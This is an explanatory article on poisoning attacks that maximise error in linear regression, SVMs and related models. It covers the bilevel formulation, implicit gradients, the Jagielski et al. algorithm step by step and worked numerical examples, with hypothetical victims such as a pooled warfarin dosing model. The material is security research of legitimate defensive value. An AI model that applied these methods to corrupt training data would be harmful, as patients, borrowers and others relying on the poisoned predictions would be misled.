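# Poisoning attacks that maximise mean squared error in linear regression and neural networks, and the white-box knowledge they assume

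## Regression, squared error and the attacker's problem

A poisoning attack on a regression model corrupts its training data so that the trained model makes wrong predictions. The attacker adds examples to the training set or alters existing ones, but does not modify the trained model directly. Hospitals, lenders and engineers use regression to estimate drug doses, interest rates and machine wear, often with data from many sources, any of which could in principle supply poisoned examples.

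The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). Most work over the next decade concerned classifiers such as spam filters. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. The attacker in this study tries to maximise the model's mean squared error. In the strongest version, the attacker has white-box knowledge, meaning knowledge of the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and even the trained parameters. Few outsiders know that much about someone else's model, so it matters which parts of the attack need it.

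### Regression and its error

Regression means predicting a number rather than a category, as classification does. Each training example pairs a list of features, $x$, with a response, $y$. For a house, the features might be floor area, number of rooms and district, and the response might be the sale price. Before training, analysts usually replace each categorical feature with one column per option, which holds a 1 if the option applies and a 0 otherwise (one-hot encoding). They also rescale the numerical features to lie between 0 and 1. The house-price data that Jagielski and colleagues attacked covers 1,460 houses with 81 features, which become 275 columns after encoding.

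A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias $b$:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

Training means choosing $w$ and $b$, which together go by the name $\theta$. The usual yardstick is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared gaps between prediction and truth over $n$ examples:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

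Squaring makes large errors count far more than small ones, so an error of 0.3 adds nine times as much as one of 0.1. A poisoner can exploit this, because a few examples far from the fitted line pull on it harder than many examples close by.

A model with many features can fit the accidents of its training data and then predict badly on new cases. To discourage this, most methods minimise the MSE plus a penalty on large weights, $\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE} + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the analyst typically picks it by checking which value predicts best on examples held back from training. The common linear methods differ only in $\Omega$:

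| Method | Penalty $\Omega(w)$ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | none |
| Ridge regression | $\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$, half the sum of the squared weights |
| LASSO | $\lVert w\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute weights |
| Elastic net | $\rho\lVert w\rVert_1 + (1-\rho)\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$, a mixture, often with $\rho = 0.5$ |

Ridge shrinks all the weights towards zero. LASSO tends to set some of them to exactly zero, which drops those features from the model.

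A neural network replaces the single weighted sum with layers of them. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that turns negative values into zero, and the last layer gives the prediction. No formula yields the best weights, so developers search for them by gradient descent. Training starts from random weights. The computer works out the gradient of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew slightly, and then moves every weight a small step the opposite way:

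$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

The learning rate, $\eta$, sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this step many times, usually estimating the gradient from a small random batch of examples. A network's loss has many low points, so the final weights depend on the random start and the number of steps as well as on the data. Ridge regression has exactly one best choice of $w$ and $b$ for a given training set and any $\lambda$ above zero. The computer finds it by solving a system of linear equations, so the result doesn't depend on a random start or a number of steps.

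### What counts as poisoning

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. In an evasion attack, the adversary instead alters the input to a trained model. For example, someone who misstates the floor area of a house to get a higher valuation is evading, which doesn't affect the model's valuations of other houses. If the same person had added false sales to the training data, everyone's valuations could be wrong until the owner of the model cleaned the data and retrained it.

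An availability attack raises error on predictions in general, so that the model becomes useless. Maximising MSE over all clean data is an attack of this kind. An integrity attack targets chosen cases, such as one patient or one district, and tries to leave all other predictions intact to avoid detection. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, classify backdoors as integrity attacks because the poisoned model behaves normally until an input carries a particular trigger. The mathematics of the two attacks is nearly the same, since the attacker only has to change the examples on which they measure success.

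Two limits keep the problem realistic. The first is the poisoning rate, the share of the whole training set that the attacker controls. With $p$ poisoning points and $n$ clean ones, the rate is $p/(n+p)$, so adding 25 poisoning points to 100 clean ones gives a rate of 20%. (Some papers quote $p/n$, which would be 25% here.) The second is a permitted range for every value, normally the range of the clean data, which is 0 to 1 after rescaling. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) justify this limit in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* by noting that a room temperature of −400 degrees would raise suspicion at once.

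The plausible poisoning rate depends on how the data is collected. Müller and colleagues consider a model that predicts the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin for each patient. Too high a dose causes bleeding, and too low a dose lets clots form. To build such a model, researchers from more than 20 teams in nine countries pooled their patient records, which the National Human Genome Research Institute describes as freely available to scientists. Müller and colleagues count 59 contributors, each supplying about 1.7% of the data on average. A single dishonest contributor could therefore reach a poisoning rate near 2%, which in their tests was enough to make dose predictions noticeably worse. They suggest that the attacker could be a malicious doctor, a company trying to damage a rival's reputation, or a speculator betting against the rival's shares. The attack is hypothetical, but it would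 not require a break-in, and free access to the pooled records would let the attacker study most of the clean data in advance.

Attackers can also poison training data through sensors. NIST describes detectors that watch industrial plants for cyberattacks and whose operators often retrain them on fresh readings, because the plant's normal behaviour drifts. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that retraining can teach the detector to overlook a later attack. That is closer to an integrity attack, but any regression model that learns from devices in the field is exposed in the same way. Jagielski and colleagues observe that earlier work rarely used poisoning rates above 20%, on the reasoning that an attacker controls only a small fraction of participants. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues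 (2026) disagree where sensors are concerned. They argue that plants tend to buy from a few suppliers, so many devices share the same vulnerabilities, and an attacker who can compromise one can compromise many more with almost no extra effort. Both assumptions seem right for their own settings, so damage measured at a 20% poisoning rate may be quite relevant to a factory full of identical sensors but is little guide to what the warfarin contributor could do.

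### The bilevel problem

Write $D_{tr}$ for the clean training set, $D_p$ for the poisoning points and $D'$ for a set of clean examples on which the attacker measures the damage. The attack is then

$$\max_{D_p}\ \mathcal{W}(D', \theta^\star) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\ \theta)$$

The attacker chooses the poisoning points $D_p$ to maximise the loss on clean data, $\mathcal{W}$, given that the victim will train on the clean set plus $D_p$ and obtain the parameters that best fit that mixture. This is a bilevel problem, because the victim's training (the inner problem) is a constraint on the attacker's choice (the outer problem). Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, describe it as a game between a leader and a follower, in which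 the attacker moves first, knowing that the victim will then fit the model as well as possible.

The attacker can use the clean training points as $D'$, as Guedes-Ayala and colleagues do, or a separate validation set. Jagielski and colleagues tried both. Either way, the poisoning points affect $\mathcal{W}$ only by shifting $\theta^\star$, so the attacker has to work out how the trained parameters respond to each change in the data.

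A model with no features at all shows the mechanism. Suppose the prediction is just a constant $b$, which training by least squares sets to the average response. If the clean responses average $\bar{y}$ and every poisoning point has response $y_p$, then at poisoning rate $\varepsilon$ the victim ends up with

$$b = \bar{y} + \varepsilon\,(y_p - \bar{y})$$

and the MSE on the clean data rises by exactly $\varepsilon^2 (y_p - \bar{y})^2$. The attacker's best move is to put $y_p$ at whichever end of the permitted range lies farther from the clean average. Take a clean average of 0.3, a clean MSE of 0.02 and a poisoning rate of 20%. Poisoning points with response 1 then drag the prediction from 0.3 to 0.44 and nearly double the error, to 0.0396. The formula also shows why the range has to be there. Without it a single poisoning point could push the error as high as the attacker liked, simply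 by carrying an enormous response, and the question of how much damage is possible would have no answer.

With real features, the victim's parameters all change together, the effect of one poisoning point depends on where the others are, and no such simple formula is available in general. The attacker can't try every candidate set of points either, because testing each one means training the victim's model on it and measuring the error, and there are far too many. If each of the 275 columns in the house-price data could only be 0 or 1, there would be about $6 \times 10^{82}$ possible feature vectors for one poisoning point. One-hot encoding rules out most of them, but even two options for each of the 81 original features would leave about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$. Trying all of those for a single point would take more than 70 billion years at a million retrainings per second.

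Practical attacks therefore start from some initial points and use gradients to improve them. This takes far less computation than exhaustive search but still a lot, since, as Biggio and Roli point out, the attacker has to retrain the model repeatedly as the points move. It also isn't guaranteed to find the worst attack, because a gradient only shows which small change helps from the current position. Proving that no better set of points exists is hard even for simple models. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) rewrote the bilevel problem to suit software that searches for global optima, and certifying an optimum was still difficult. So the damage a paper reports from a gradient attack is normally a lower bound on what a white-box attacker could achieve.

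### A response that can move

Costa and colleagues study a classifier. Their attacker fixes the label of every poisoning point at 0 or 1 before the optimisation begins, and then optimises only the features. Jagielski and colleagues started from gradient attacks on classifiers that do much the same. Those attacks copy some training examples, flip the labels and then adjust only the features. They have little alternative, because class labels are discrete and gradient methods need values that can change continuously.

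In regression the response is a number, so the attacker can calculate how a small change in a poisoning point's response would affect the clean error, as for any feature, and can optimise the features and response together. Jagielski and colleagues introduced this joint optimisation. In a later attack, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues hold the responses fixed, partly to keep their comparison with earlier methods fair.

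The extra freedom has little obvious value in the constant-prediction example, where the best response sat at one end of the range, much like a flipped label. Once features matter, though, the better end can differ from one poisoning point to the next and can depend on where the other points are. An attacker who worries about detection may want neither end, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that such an attacker will often do better with many slightly wrong points than with a few glaring ones.

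Small changes to the training data can greatly increase a regression model's error. In an experiment in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker could change the training data by at most 3% of the magnitude of the response vector (the list of all training responses). The attack more than doubled the model's error on clean validation data, from 8.48, and remained effective on test data that the attacker had not optimised against. Class labels can't be changed by small amounts in this way, since a label of 0 either stays 0 or becomes 1.

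## The attack on support vector machines and its general form

The gradient attacks on regression developed from a 2012 attack on the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier then popular for spam filtering and malware detection. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov worked out how the trained classifier changes when one training point moves slightly. The same calculation works for any model whose training ends at a well-defined optimum, including ridge regression.

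### How an SVM depends on its training points

An SVM sorts examples into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. In the simplest version it computes $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, just as linear regression does, and predicts the class from the sign. Where several boundaries separate the classes, training picks the one with the widest empty strip on either side, the margin. Real classes usually overlap, so training also tolerates points inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. Each such point has a cost, the hinge loss:

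$$\ell(y, f(x)) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - y f(x)\right)$$

The hinge loss is zero for a point on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin, and it rises linearly as the point moves into the margin and across the boundary. Training minimises $\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \ell(y_i, f(x_i))$, where a larger $C$ penalises margin violations more heavily.

The trained weights turn out to be a sum over the training points, $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$. The multiplier $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and $C$ and measures how hard point $i$ pulls on the boundary. It depends on where the point sits, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*:

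| Position of the training point | Multiplier | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Correct side, outside the margin | $\alpha_i = 0$ | reserve point |
| Exactly on the edge of the margin | $0 < \alpha_i < C$ | margin support vector |
| Inside the margin or on the wrong side | $\alpha_i = C$ | error support vector |

Deleting a reserve point would not change the classifier. An error support vector's multiplier is already at its maximum. When the data changes slightly, only the bias $b$ and the multipliers of the margin support vectors change.

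### Moving a mislabelled point

The attacker copies an example, flips its label, and then changes only its features. The attacker measures the damage by summing the hinge loss over a separate validation set of clean examples. The number of misclassified examples would measure the damage more directly, but it changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

The attacker trains the SVM with the poisoning point in place, computes the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the point's features, and moves the point a small fixed distance in the direction of steepest increase. They repeat these steps until a move barely increases the loss.

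The hard part is the gradient, because the poisoning point affects the validation loss by changing the trained classifier. Biggio and colleagues get it from the conditions that hold at the SVM's optimum. Every margin support vector $x_s$ satisfies $y_s f(x_s) = 1$ exactly, and the multipliers balance across the two classes, $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. If the poisoning point $x_c$ moves a tiny distance and the victim retrains, these equations must still hold. So the changes in the multipliers and in $b$ have to cancel whatever the move disturbed. For a poisoning point that violates the margin, as a mislabelled point normally does, differentiating the first condition in one feature $u$ of that point gives

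$$\sum_{j \in S} y_j\,(x_j \cdot x_s)\,\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial u} + \frac{\partial b}{\partial u} = -\,\alpha_c\, y_c\,\frac{\partial (x_c \cdot x_s)}{\partial u}$$

for every $x_s$ in the set $S$ of margin support vectors. The balance condition adds one more equation. With ten margin support vectors there are eleven linear equations in eleven unknowns, which a computer solves at once. The solution shows how the whole classifier shifts, and from that the attacker can calculate the change in loss at each validation point. (The final formula in the 2012 paper lacks a minus sign that its own definition of the loss implies. Anyone who implements it literally will move the point the wrong way.)

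The right-hand side is proportional to $\alpha_c$, the poisoning point's own multiplier. If the point moves into a region where its false label looks correct, it becomes a reserve point, $\alpha_c$ drops to zero and the gradient vanishes. The attack then stops making progress, so Biggio and colleagues advise against starting too close to such a region.

These equations hold only while each training point stays in its row of the table. If a clean point moves off the edge of the margin and becomes a reserve point, its equation no longer applies and its multiplier stays at zero. The remaining points then respond differently to further moves of the poisoning point, so the old gradient is wrong. Biggio and colleagues found no efficient way to calculate how far the poisoning point can move before this happens, so they take many tiny steps and update the SVM solution after each one.

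The method also works for SVMs with curved boundaries, which replace the dot product $x_j \cdot x_s$ with another measure of similarity, called a kernel. The attacker only needs the kernel's gradient. In a test on two artificial clusters of points, the attack found a good local maximum of the error with both a straight and a curved boundary. With the straight boundary, the poisoning point ended at a corner of the permitted square, much as the best response in the constant-prediction example was at the end of its range.

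### One bad digit in a hundred

Biggio and colleagues then attacked linear SVMs with $C = 1$ that distinguish two handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, or 4 and 0). The images come from MNIST, a standard collection, and each has 28 × 28 pixels, which serve as 784 features between 0 and 1. For each pair of digits, they drew 100 images for training and 500 for validation, and measured the final error on MNIST's separate test images.

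A single poisoning point, a poisoning rate of about 1%, raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. A mislabelled image that the attack hadn't yet changed did much less harm, so most of the damage came from the optimisation. The optimisation also straightened the foot of a 7 labelled as a 1 and rounded the lower part of a 9 labelled as an 8. In further runs that added more poisoning points one at a time, the average error kept rising, though results varied widely between random draws of the data.

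The tiny training set probably explains much of this effect. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticise early evaluations for using very small samples. They ran several newer attacks on linear SVMs, adding three poisoning points for every 100 clean ones. The best attack raised the error by less than 4 percentage points on the tasks of separating the digits 1 from 7 and 6 from 9, but by more than 30 points on the Enron spam data. They also prove, for idealised bell-shaped data, that linear classifiers resist poisoning when the classes lie far apart and vary little, and the poisoning points are confined to a small range. The digit data fit these conditions better than the emails do. A result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about another, and this is probably true of regression too.

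Biggio and colleagues also name a practical obstacle. Their attacker chooses the false label, but in many systems someone else supplies the labels. A spammer, for example, can send any email but can't make the recipients mark it as legitimate.

### The implicit gradient

Other models allow the same reasoning, and it becomes simpler when the training loss is smooth. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) set out the general version in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. It starts from the fact that training ends where the gradient of the loss in the parameters is zero:

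$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\ \theta^\star) = 0$$

Now move one poisoning point $x_c$ slightly and retrain. The gradient must be zero at the new parameters as well, so its total change is zero. That change has two parts, one from the altered data and one from the shift in the parameters:

$$\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} + \left(\frac{\partial \theta^\star}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L} = 0$$

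The first term is a mixed second derivative. It measures how the slope of the loss in each parameter changes as each feature of $x_c$ changes. The matrix $\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is the Hessian, which holds the second derivative of the loss for every pair of parameters and so describes how sharply the loss curves around the optimum. The unknown is $\partial \theta^\star / \partial x_c$, the response of the trained parameters to the poisoning point. Since the equation is linear in this unknown, the attacker can solve for it:

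$$\left(\frac{\partial \theta^\star}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top} = -\left(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\right)\left(\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}\right)^{-1}$$

The chain rule then links the parameters to the attacker's objective $\mathcal{W}$, the loss on clean data:

$$\nabla_{x_c} \mathcal{W} = -\left(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\right)\left(\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}\right)^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{W}$$

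This is the implicit gradient. The name comes from the fact that the attacker never needs a formula for $\theta^\star$ itself, only the condition that $\theta^\star$ satisfies. (A kernel SVM needs one extra term, because its predictions use the training points directly.)

The constant-prediction model gives a quick check. Take 80 clean responses that average 0.3 and 20 poisoning points with response 0.8, so that training yields $b = 0.4$. The loss is the MSE over all 100 points, and the attacker is about to change the response of one poisoning point. The mixed derivative is −2/100, the Hessian is the single number 2, and the gradient of the clean error in $b$ is $2 \times (0.4 - 0.3) = 0.2$. The implicit gradient is therefore

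$$-(-0.02) \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2 = 0.002$$

Raising that one response by 0.1 should add about 0.0002 to the clean MSE. Retraining gives $b = 0.401$ and an actual rise of 0.000201. If all the poisoning points had started at 0.3, the last factor would have been zero, so the attacker would have had no direction to follow, even though the attack could still have done a lot of damage. This is one reason gradient attacks start from points that are already wrong.

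The inverse Hessian explains why some models are easier to poison than others. A poisoning point barely moves the parameters where the loss on the clean data curves sharply, but moves them a long way where that loss is nearly flat. Ridge regression adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every weight, so a stronger penalty makes the weights harder to move.

The derivation requires the inner problem's loss to be twice differentiable, with a Hessian that has an inverse. Ideally the loss is also convex, so that any point where its gradient is zero is a global minimum. Costa and colleagues prove that a squared penalty gives logistic regression a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction, and ridge regression has the same property. In ordinary least squares, the Hessian may have no inverse. For example, after one-hot encoding, the columns for a house's district always add up to 1, which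 duplicates the bias. Infinitely many combinations of weights and bias then fit equally well, and the Hessian has no inverse unless the analyst drops a column.

The training loss of a neural network is not convex, and developers rarely train one to an exact optimum. Inverting the Hessian also takes a great deal of computation when a model has many parameters. For linear regression, however, each factor has a simple closed form.

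### LASSO, ridge and elastic net

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, extended the attack to the three penalised linear models, which they treated as tools for feature selection, where an analyst keeps the features with the largest weights. The task was still classification. The models fitted the class labels by squared error, and the sign of $f(x)$ gave the predicted class.

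Squared error is smooth, so the attacker no longer has to track which training points are support vectors. The LASSO penalty brings back a related problem, because the absolute value of a weight has a kink at zero and therefore no single slope there. In principle, the attacker would have to explore many possible directions. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by using the optimality condition, which fixes the penalty's slope at the trained solution by requiring it to exactly balance the slope of the squared error.

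Xiao and colleagues also changed the outer problem. Their attacker measures damage on the clean training data and adds the victim's penalty term, so there is no need to collect a validation set. Biggio and colleagues placed poisoning points one at a time, whereas Xiao and colleagues revisit all the points in turn, which lets them adjust earlier points to suit later ones. Their algorithm keeps the result of each step within the permitted range and tries several step lengths instead of using a fixed one.

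The test case was malware in PDF files. The features were counts of 114 keywords from each file's internal structure, capped at 20 per keyword to limit the attacker. Each of five runs used 300 files for training and 5,000 for testing. Adding 75 poisoning points, 20% of the resulting training set, raised LASSO's classification error from about 2% to about 20%. Ridge and the elastic net did slightly better. Random copies with flipped labels did far less damage. The attack worked about as well when the attacker computed the points on 300 other files from the same sources.

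The effect on feature selection appeared sooner. Xiao and colleagues compared the 30 highest-weighted features before and after the attack. With less than 5% of the training data poisoned, the features LASSO chose overlapped with its original choices little more than a random selection would. The researchers suggest that ridge's selection was more stable because ridge spreads weight over many features, so each training point has less influence on the ranking.

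These figures probably overstate the damage to a careful victim. Xiao and colleagues kept the penalty strength $\lambda$ constant as the poisoning rate grew, but an analyst would normally retune it for each training set. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, let $\lambda$ adjust in attacks on classifiers with a ridge penalty. The best $\lambda$ rose with the number of poisoning points, and this increase offset part of the harm. But their victim picks $\lambda$ using a small set of trusted clean data, and someone who tunes on poisoned data can't count on the same protection.

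### Any convex learner

In February 2015, a few months before the PDF study, Mei and Zhu (2015) published a more general treatment, *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*. They showed that the attacker can replace the inner problem with its optimality conditions for a broad family of convex learners, including those with constrained parameters. The implicit function theorem then guarantees that the trained parameters change smoothly with small changes in the data, provided that the conditions are continuously differentiable and the matrix to invert has full rank. The method requires the attacker to change continuous quantities, such as features or regression responses. Mei and Zhu left the choice of which class labels to flip for later work.

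Their attacker usually wants to produce a particular model while changing the data as little as possible. The outer problem therefore minimises the sum of the distance from the desired outcome and the size of the changes to the data. In one example, the attacker alters 1,600 wine records so that an SVM rates quality almost entirely by alcohol content. In another, a logistic regression spam filter learns to ignore the word "credit".

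The third example is an attack on ordinary least squares. The data gives the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The fitted line falls by about 0.1 days per year, a sign of warming, and the attacker wants to flatten it by changing only the responses. The best attack depends on how the attacker measures the changes. If the attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes, the optimal attack tilts the whole series. For a slope of exactly −0.1, the attacker removes five days of ice from 1900, adds five to 2000 and changes the years between in proportion. If the attacker minimises the sum of the absolute changes, the optimal attack changes only the last year, which would need about 172 extra days of ice. Both attacks bring the slope to zero, but anyone who looked at the data would notice the second.

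### Who first poisoned linear regression

Jagielski and colleagues wrote in 2018 that "no poisoning attack has ever been considered in regression settings". They cited Mei and Zhu, but only among attacks on classifiers. Two years later, Müller and colleagues named Jagielski and colleagues' paper as the only earlier work on poisoning regression. Others have since disagreed. Costa and colleagues credit Mei and Zhu with applying their method to linear regression, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, place Mei and Zhu before Jagielski and colleagues in the history of regression poisoning.

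The Lake Mendota attack, which corrupts the training responses of a linear regression, appeared three years before the 2018 paper, as the later authors say. But the 2026 paper also lists Mei and Zhu among those who try to maximise MSE, and the lake attack doesn't do that. It stops once the slope reaches zero, whereas an attacker maximising error would keep tilting the line. Xiao and colleagues did maximise squared error plus a penalty term on linear models in 2015, but their responses were class labels that stayed fixed.

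Mei and Zhu therefore have the better claim to the first optimised poisoning of linear regression. Judging by these papers, though, Jagielski and colleagues were the first to maximise the MSE of a model that predicts numbers.

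## How poisoning points are chosen against linear regression

Jagielski and colleagues based their 2018 attack on the implicit gradient, which takes little compute to calculate exactly for linear regression. The attacker starts with corrupted copies of real training points and improves them one at a time, retraining the model after each change.

### The algorithm

All features and responses lie between 0 and 1. The attacker proceeds as follows:

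1. Copy $p$ training points, chosen at random.
2. Replace the response $y$ of each copy with $1-y$, or with $1-y$ rounded to 0 or 1.
3. Train the model on the clean data plus the copies.
4. Take one poisoning point and compute the gradient of the clean error with respect to its features, or its features and response.
5. Move the point along the gradient, and reset any value that leaves the permitted range to the nearest limit.
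6. Retrain the model and go on to the next poisoning point.
7. After a full pass, compare the clean error with its value before the pass. Start another pass unless the change is negligible.

For a house whose price is 0.2 on the rescaled range, step 2 gives a response of 0.8 without rounding and 1 with it. The features don't change, so each poisoning point starts out as a real house with a wrong price. Jagielski and colleagues also tried many other ways of choosing the initial features and were surprised that none did much better than picking training points at random.

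A line search sets how far the point moves in step 5. It starts with an initial step length and shortens it by a quarter whenever the step fails to increase the error. Jagielski and colleagues chose the initial length from seven values between 0.01 and 1, keeping the one that did the most damage at a 20% poisoning rate. They ended the attack when a pass changed the objective by less than 0.00001.

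Resetting values to the permitted range is called projection. Xiao and colleagues, whose attack on classifiers was the model for this one, project before they search. They take the full gradient step, project its end point back into range, and then try points on the straight line between the starting point and the projected point. Every point on that line is within the permitted range, so none needs correcting afterwards.

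Most of the computing time goes into retraining. Jagielski and colleagues used 1,400 records from each dataset and trained on a third of them, about 467. A 20% poisoning rate requires about 117 poisoning points, and each pass retrains the model at least that many times. The attack on ridge regression with the house-price data took about five and a half minutes on their machines. To save time, they updated several points at once on separate processor cores, so each of those updates was computed without taking the others into account.

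### The gradient in closed form

Step 4 needs to know how the trained weights $w$ and bias $b$ would change if the poisoning point $x_c$ moved slightly. Let $N = n + p$ be the size of the poisoned training set, and let $r_c = f(x_c) - y_c$ be the model's error on the poisoning point. Differentiating the conditions for a training optimum gives a system of linear equations:

$$\begin{bmatrix} \Sigma + \frac{\lambda}{2} G & \mu \\ \mu^\top & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \partial w/\partial x_c \\ \partial b/\partial x_c \end{bmatrix} = -\frac{1}{N}\begin{bmatrix} x_c w^\top + r_c I \\ w^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

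The matrix on the left is half the Hessian of the training loss. Its blocks are:

- $\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, the average product of every pair of features. Many people call it the covariance matrix, although a true covariance would first subtract the means.
- $\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i$, the average of each feature. It links the weights to the bias, since raising a weight lifts the average prediction and the bias has to compensate.
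- $1$, the curvature of the loss in the bias.
- $G$, the curvature of the penalty. It is the identity matrix $I$ for ridge regression, $(1-\rho)I$ for the elastic net, and zero for ordinary least squares and LASSO.

The right-hand side describes how moving the point changes the gradient of the training loss, which was zero at the trained weights. The term $x_c w^\top$ arises because the model's prediction at the point changes as the point moves. The term $r_c I$ arises because the point's contribution to each weight's gradient is proportional to its error times the feature's value, so changing the value changes the contribution even if the error stays the same. The bottom row, $w^\top$, is the effect on the gradient for the bias.

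Eliminating the bias makes the result easier to read. With the true covariance $C = \Sigma - \mu\mu^\top$,

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c} = -\frac{1}{N}\left(C + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}G\right)^{-1}\left[(x_c - \mu)\,w^\top + r_c I\right]$$

If the attacker also moves the response, the right-hand side of the system gains one more column, with entries $x_c/N$ and $1/N$. The corresponding change in the weights is

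$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial y_c} = \frac{1}{N}\left(C + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}G\right)^{-1}(x_c - \mu)$$

If a poisoning point's features are all average, changing its response raises or lowers the fitted plane without tilting it. The farther its features are from the average, the more a change in its response tilts the plane, particularly in directions in which the training data varies little. If nearly every house has one kitchen, for example, a few poisoning points can change the weight on the number of kitchens a lot. This helps the attacker little, though, because the clean houses hardly differ in that feature, so their predictions barely change.

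To finish the calculation, the attacker multiplies these derivatives by the gradient of the clean error in the weights and bias. For $m$ clean examples $(x'_j, y'_j)$, that gradient is

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{W} = \frac{2}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \left(f(x'_j) - y'_j\right)x'_j, \qquad \nabla_b \mathcal{W} = \frac{2}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \left(f(x'_j) - y'_j\right)$$

The house-price data has 275 columns, so the linear system has 276 equations, which a computer solves in a fraction of a second.

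Published versions of the system differ by a constant factor on the right side, which is $1/n$ in Xiao and colleagues' version and $2/n$ in Jagielski and colleagues'. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the difference to their loss, which doesn't halve the squared error. But that 2 appears on both sides of the equation and cancels, so the factor should still be one over the number of training points, with $\lambda$ halved as above. Without a penalty, the mistake only doubles the length of the gradient, which the line search can correct. With a ridge penalty, it also changes the gradient's direction somewhat.

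The system is also only approximate for LASSO, because both papers include every feature in it. When LASSO sets a weight to exactly zero, a tiny change in the data normally leaves it at zero, so an exact calculation would include only the features with nonzero weights.

Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.regression.gb_attackers* implements the attack. It uses the factor $1/n$ and solves the system by least squares, which gives an answer even when the Hessian has no inverse. Its ridge version scales the penalty inconsistently. It adds a penalty of 0.1 to $\Sigma$, an average over the training points, but trains the model with a scikit-learn function that weighs the same 0.1 against the sum of the squared errors. The gradient is therefore computed for a penalty $n$ times stronger than the one used in training, so damage measured with this code may understate what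 the attack can do to ridge regression.

### One line and one poisoning point

The model $f(x) = wx$, a line through the origin fitted with no penalty, is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose there are five clean points, at $x = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8$ and $1.0$, all on the line $y = 0.5x$. Least squares gives $w = \sum xy / \sum x^2 = 1.1/2.2 = 0.5$, and the clean MSE is zero.

The attacker copies the point $(0.4, 0.2)$ and changes its response to 1, the rounded value of $1 - 0.2$. Retraining gives

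$$w = \frac{1.1 + 0.4 \times 1}{2.2 + 0.4^2} = \frac{1.5}{2.36} = 0.636$$

The clean MSE is now $(0.636 - 0.5)^2 \times 2.2/5 = 0.0081$. With one feature and no bias, the linear system shrinks to a single equation, whose solution is

$$\frac{dw}{dx_c} = \frac{y_c - 2w x_c}{\sum x^2 + x_c^2} = \frac{1 - 0.508}{2.36} = 0.208$$

where $\sum x^2 = 2.2$ is the sum over the clean points. The derivative is positive, so moving the poisoning point to the right makes the line steeper. The line is already too steep, so the clean error rises too, at a rate of 0.025 per unit of $x_c$. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves the point from 0.4 to about 0.425 and raises the MSE to 0.0087.

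The steps shrink as the point approaches its best position, where $y_c = 2wx_c$. Substituting the formula for $w$ gives $x_c^2 + 2.2x_c - 2.2 = 0$, so $x_c \approx 0.747$. With a learning rate of 1, the attack stops slightly short of this, near 0.71, after about 30 passes, because further steps change the MSE by less than 0.00001.

| Poisoning point | Slope $w$ | Clean MSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0 |
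| $(0.4, 1)$, the start | 0.636 | 0.0081 |
| $(0.425, 1)$, after one step | 0.641 | 0.0087 |
| $(0.747, 1)$, the best position | 0.670 | 0.0127 |
| $(1, 1)$, the corner | 0.656 | 0.0107 |

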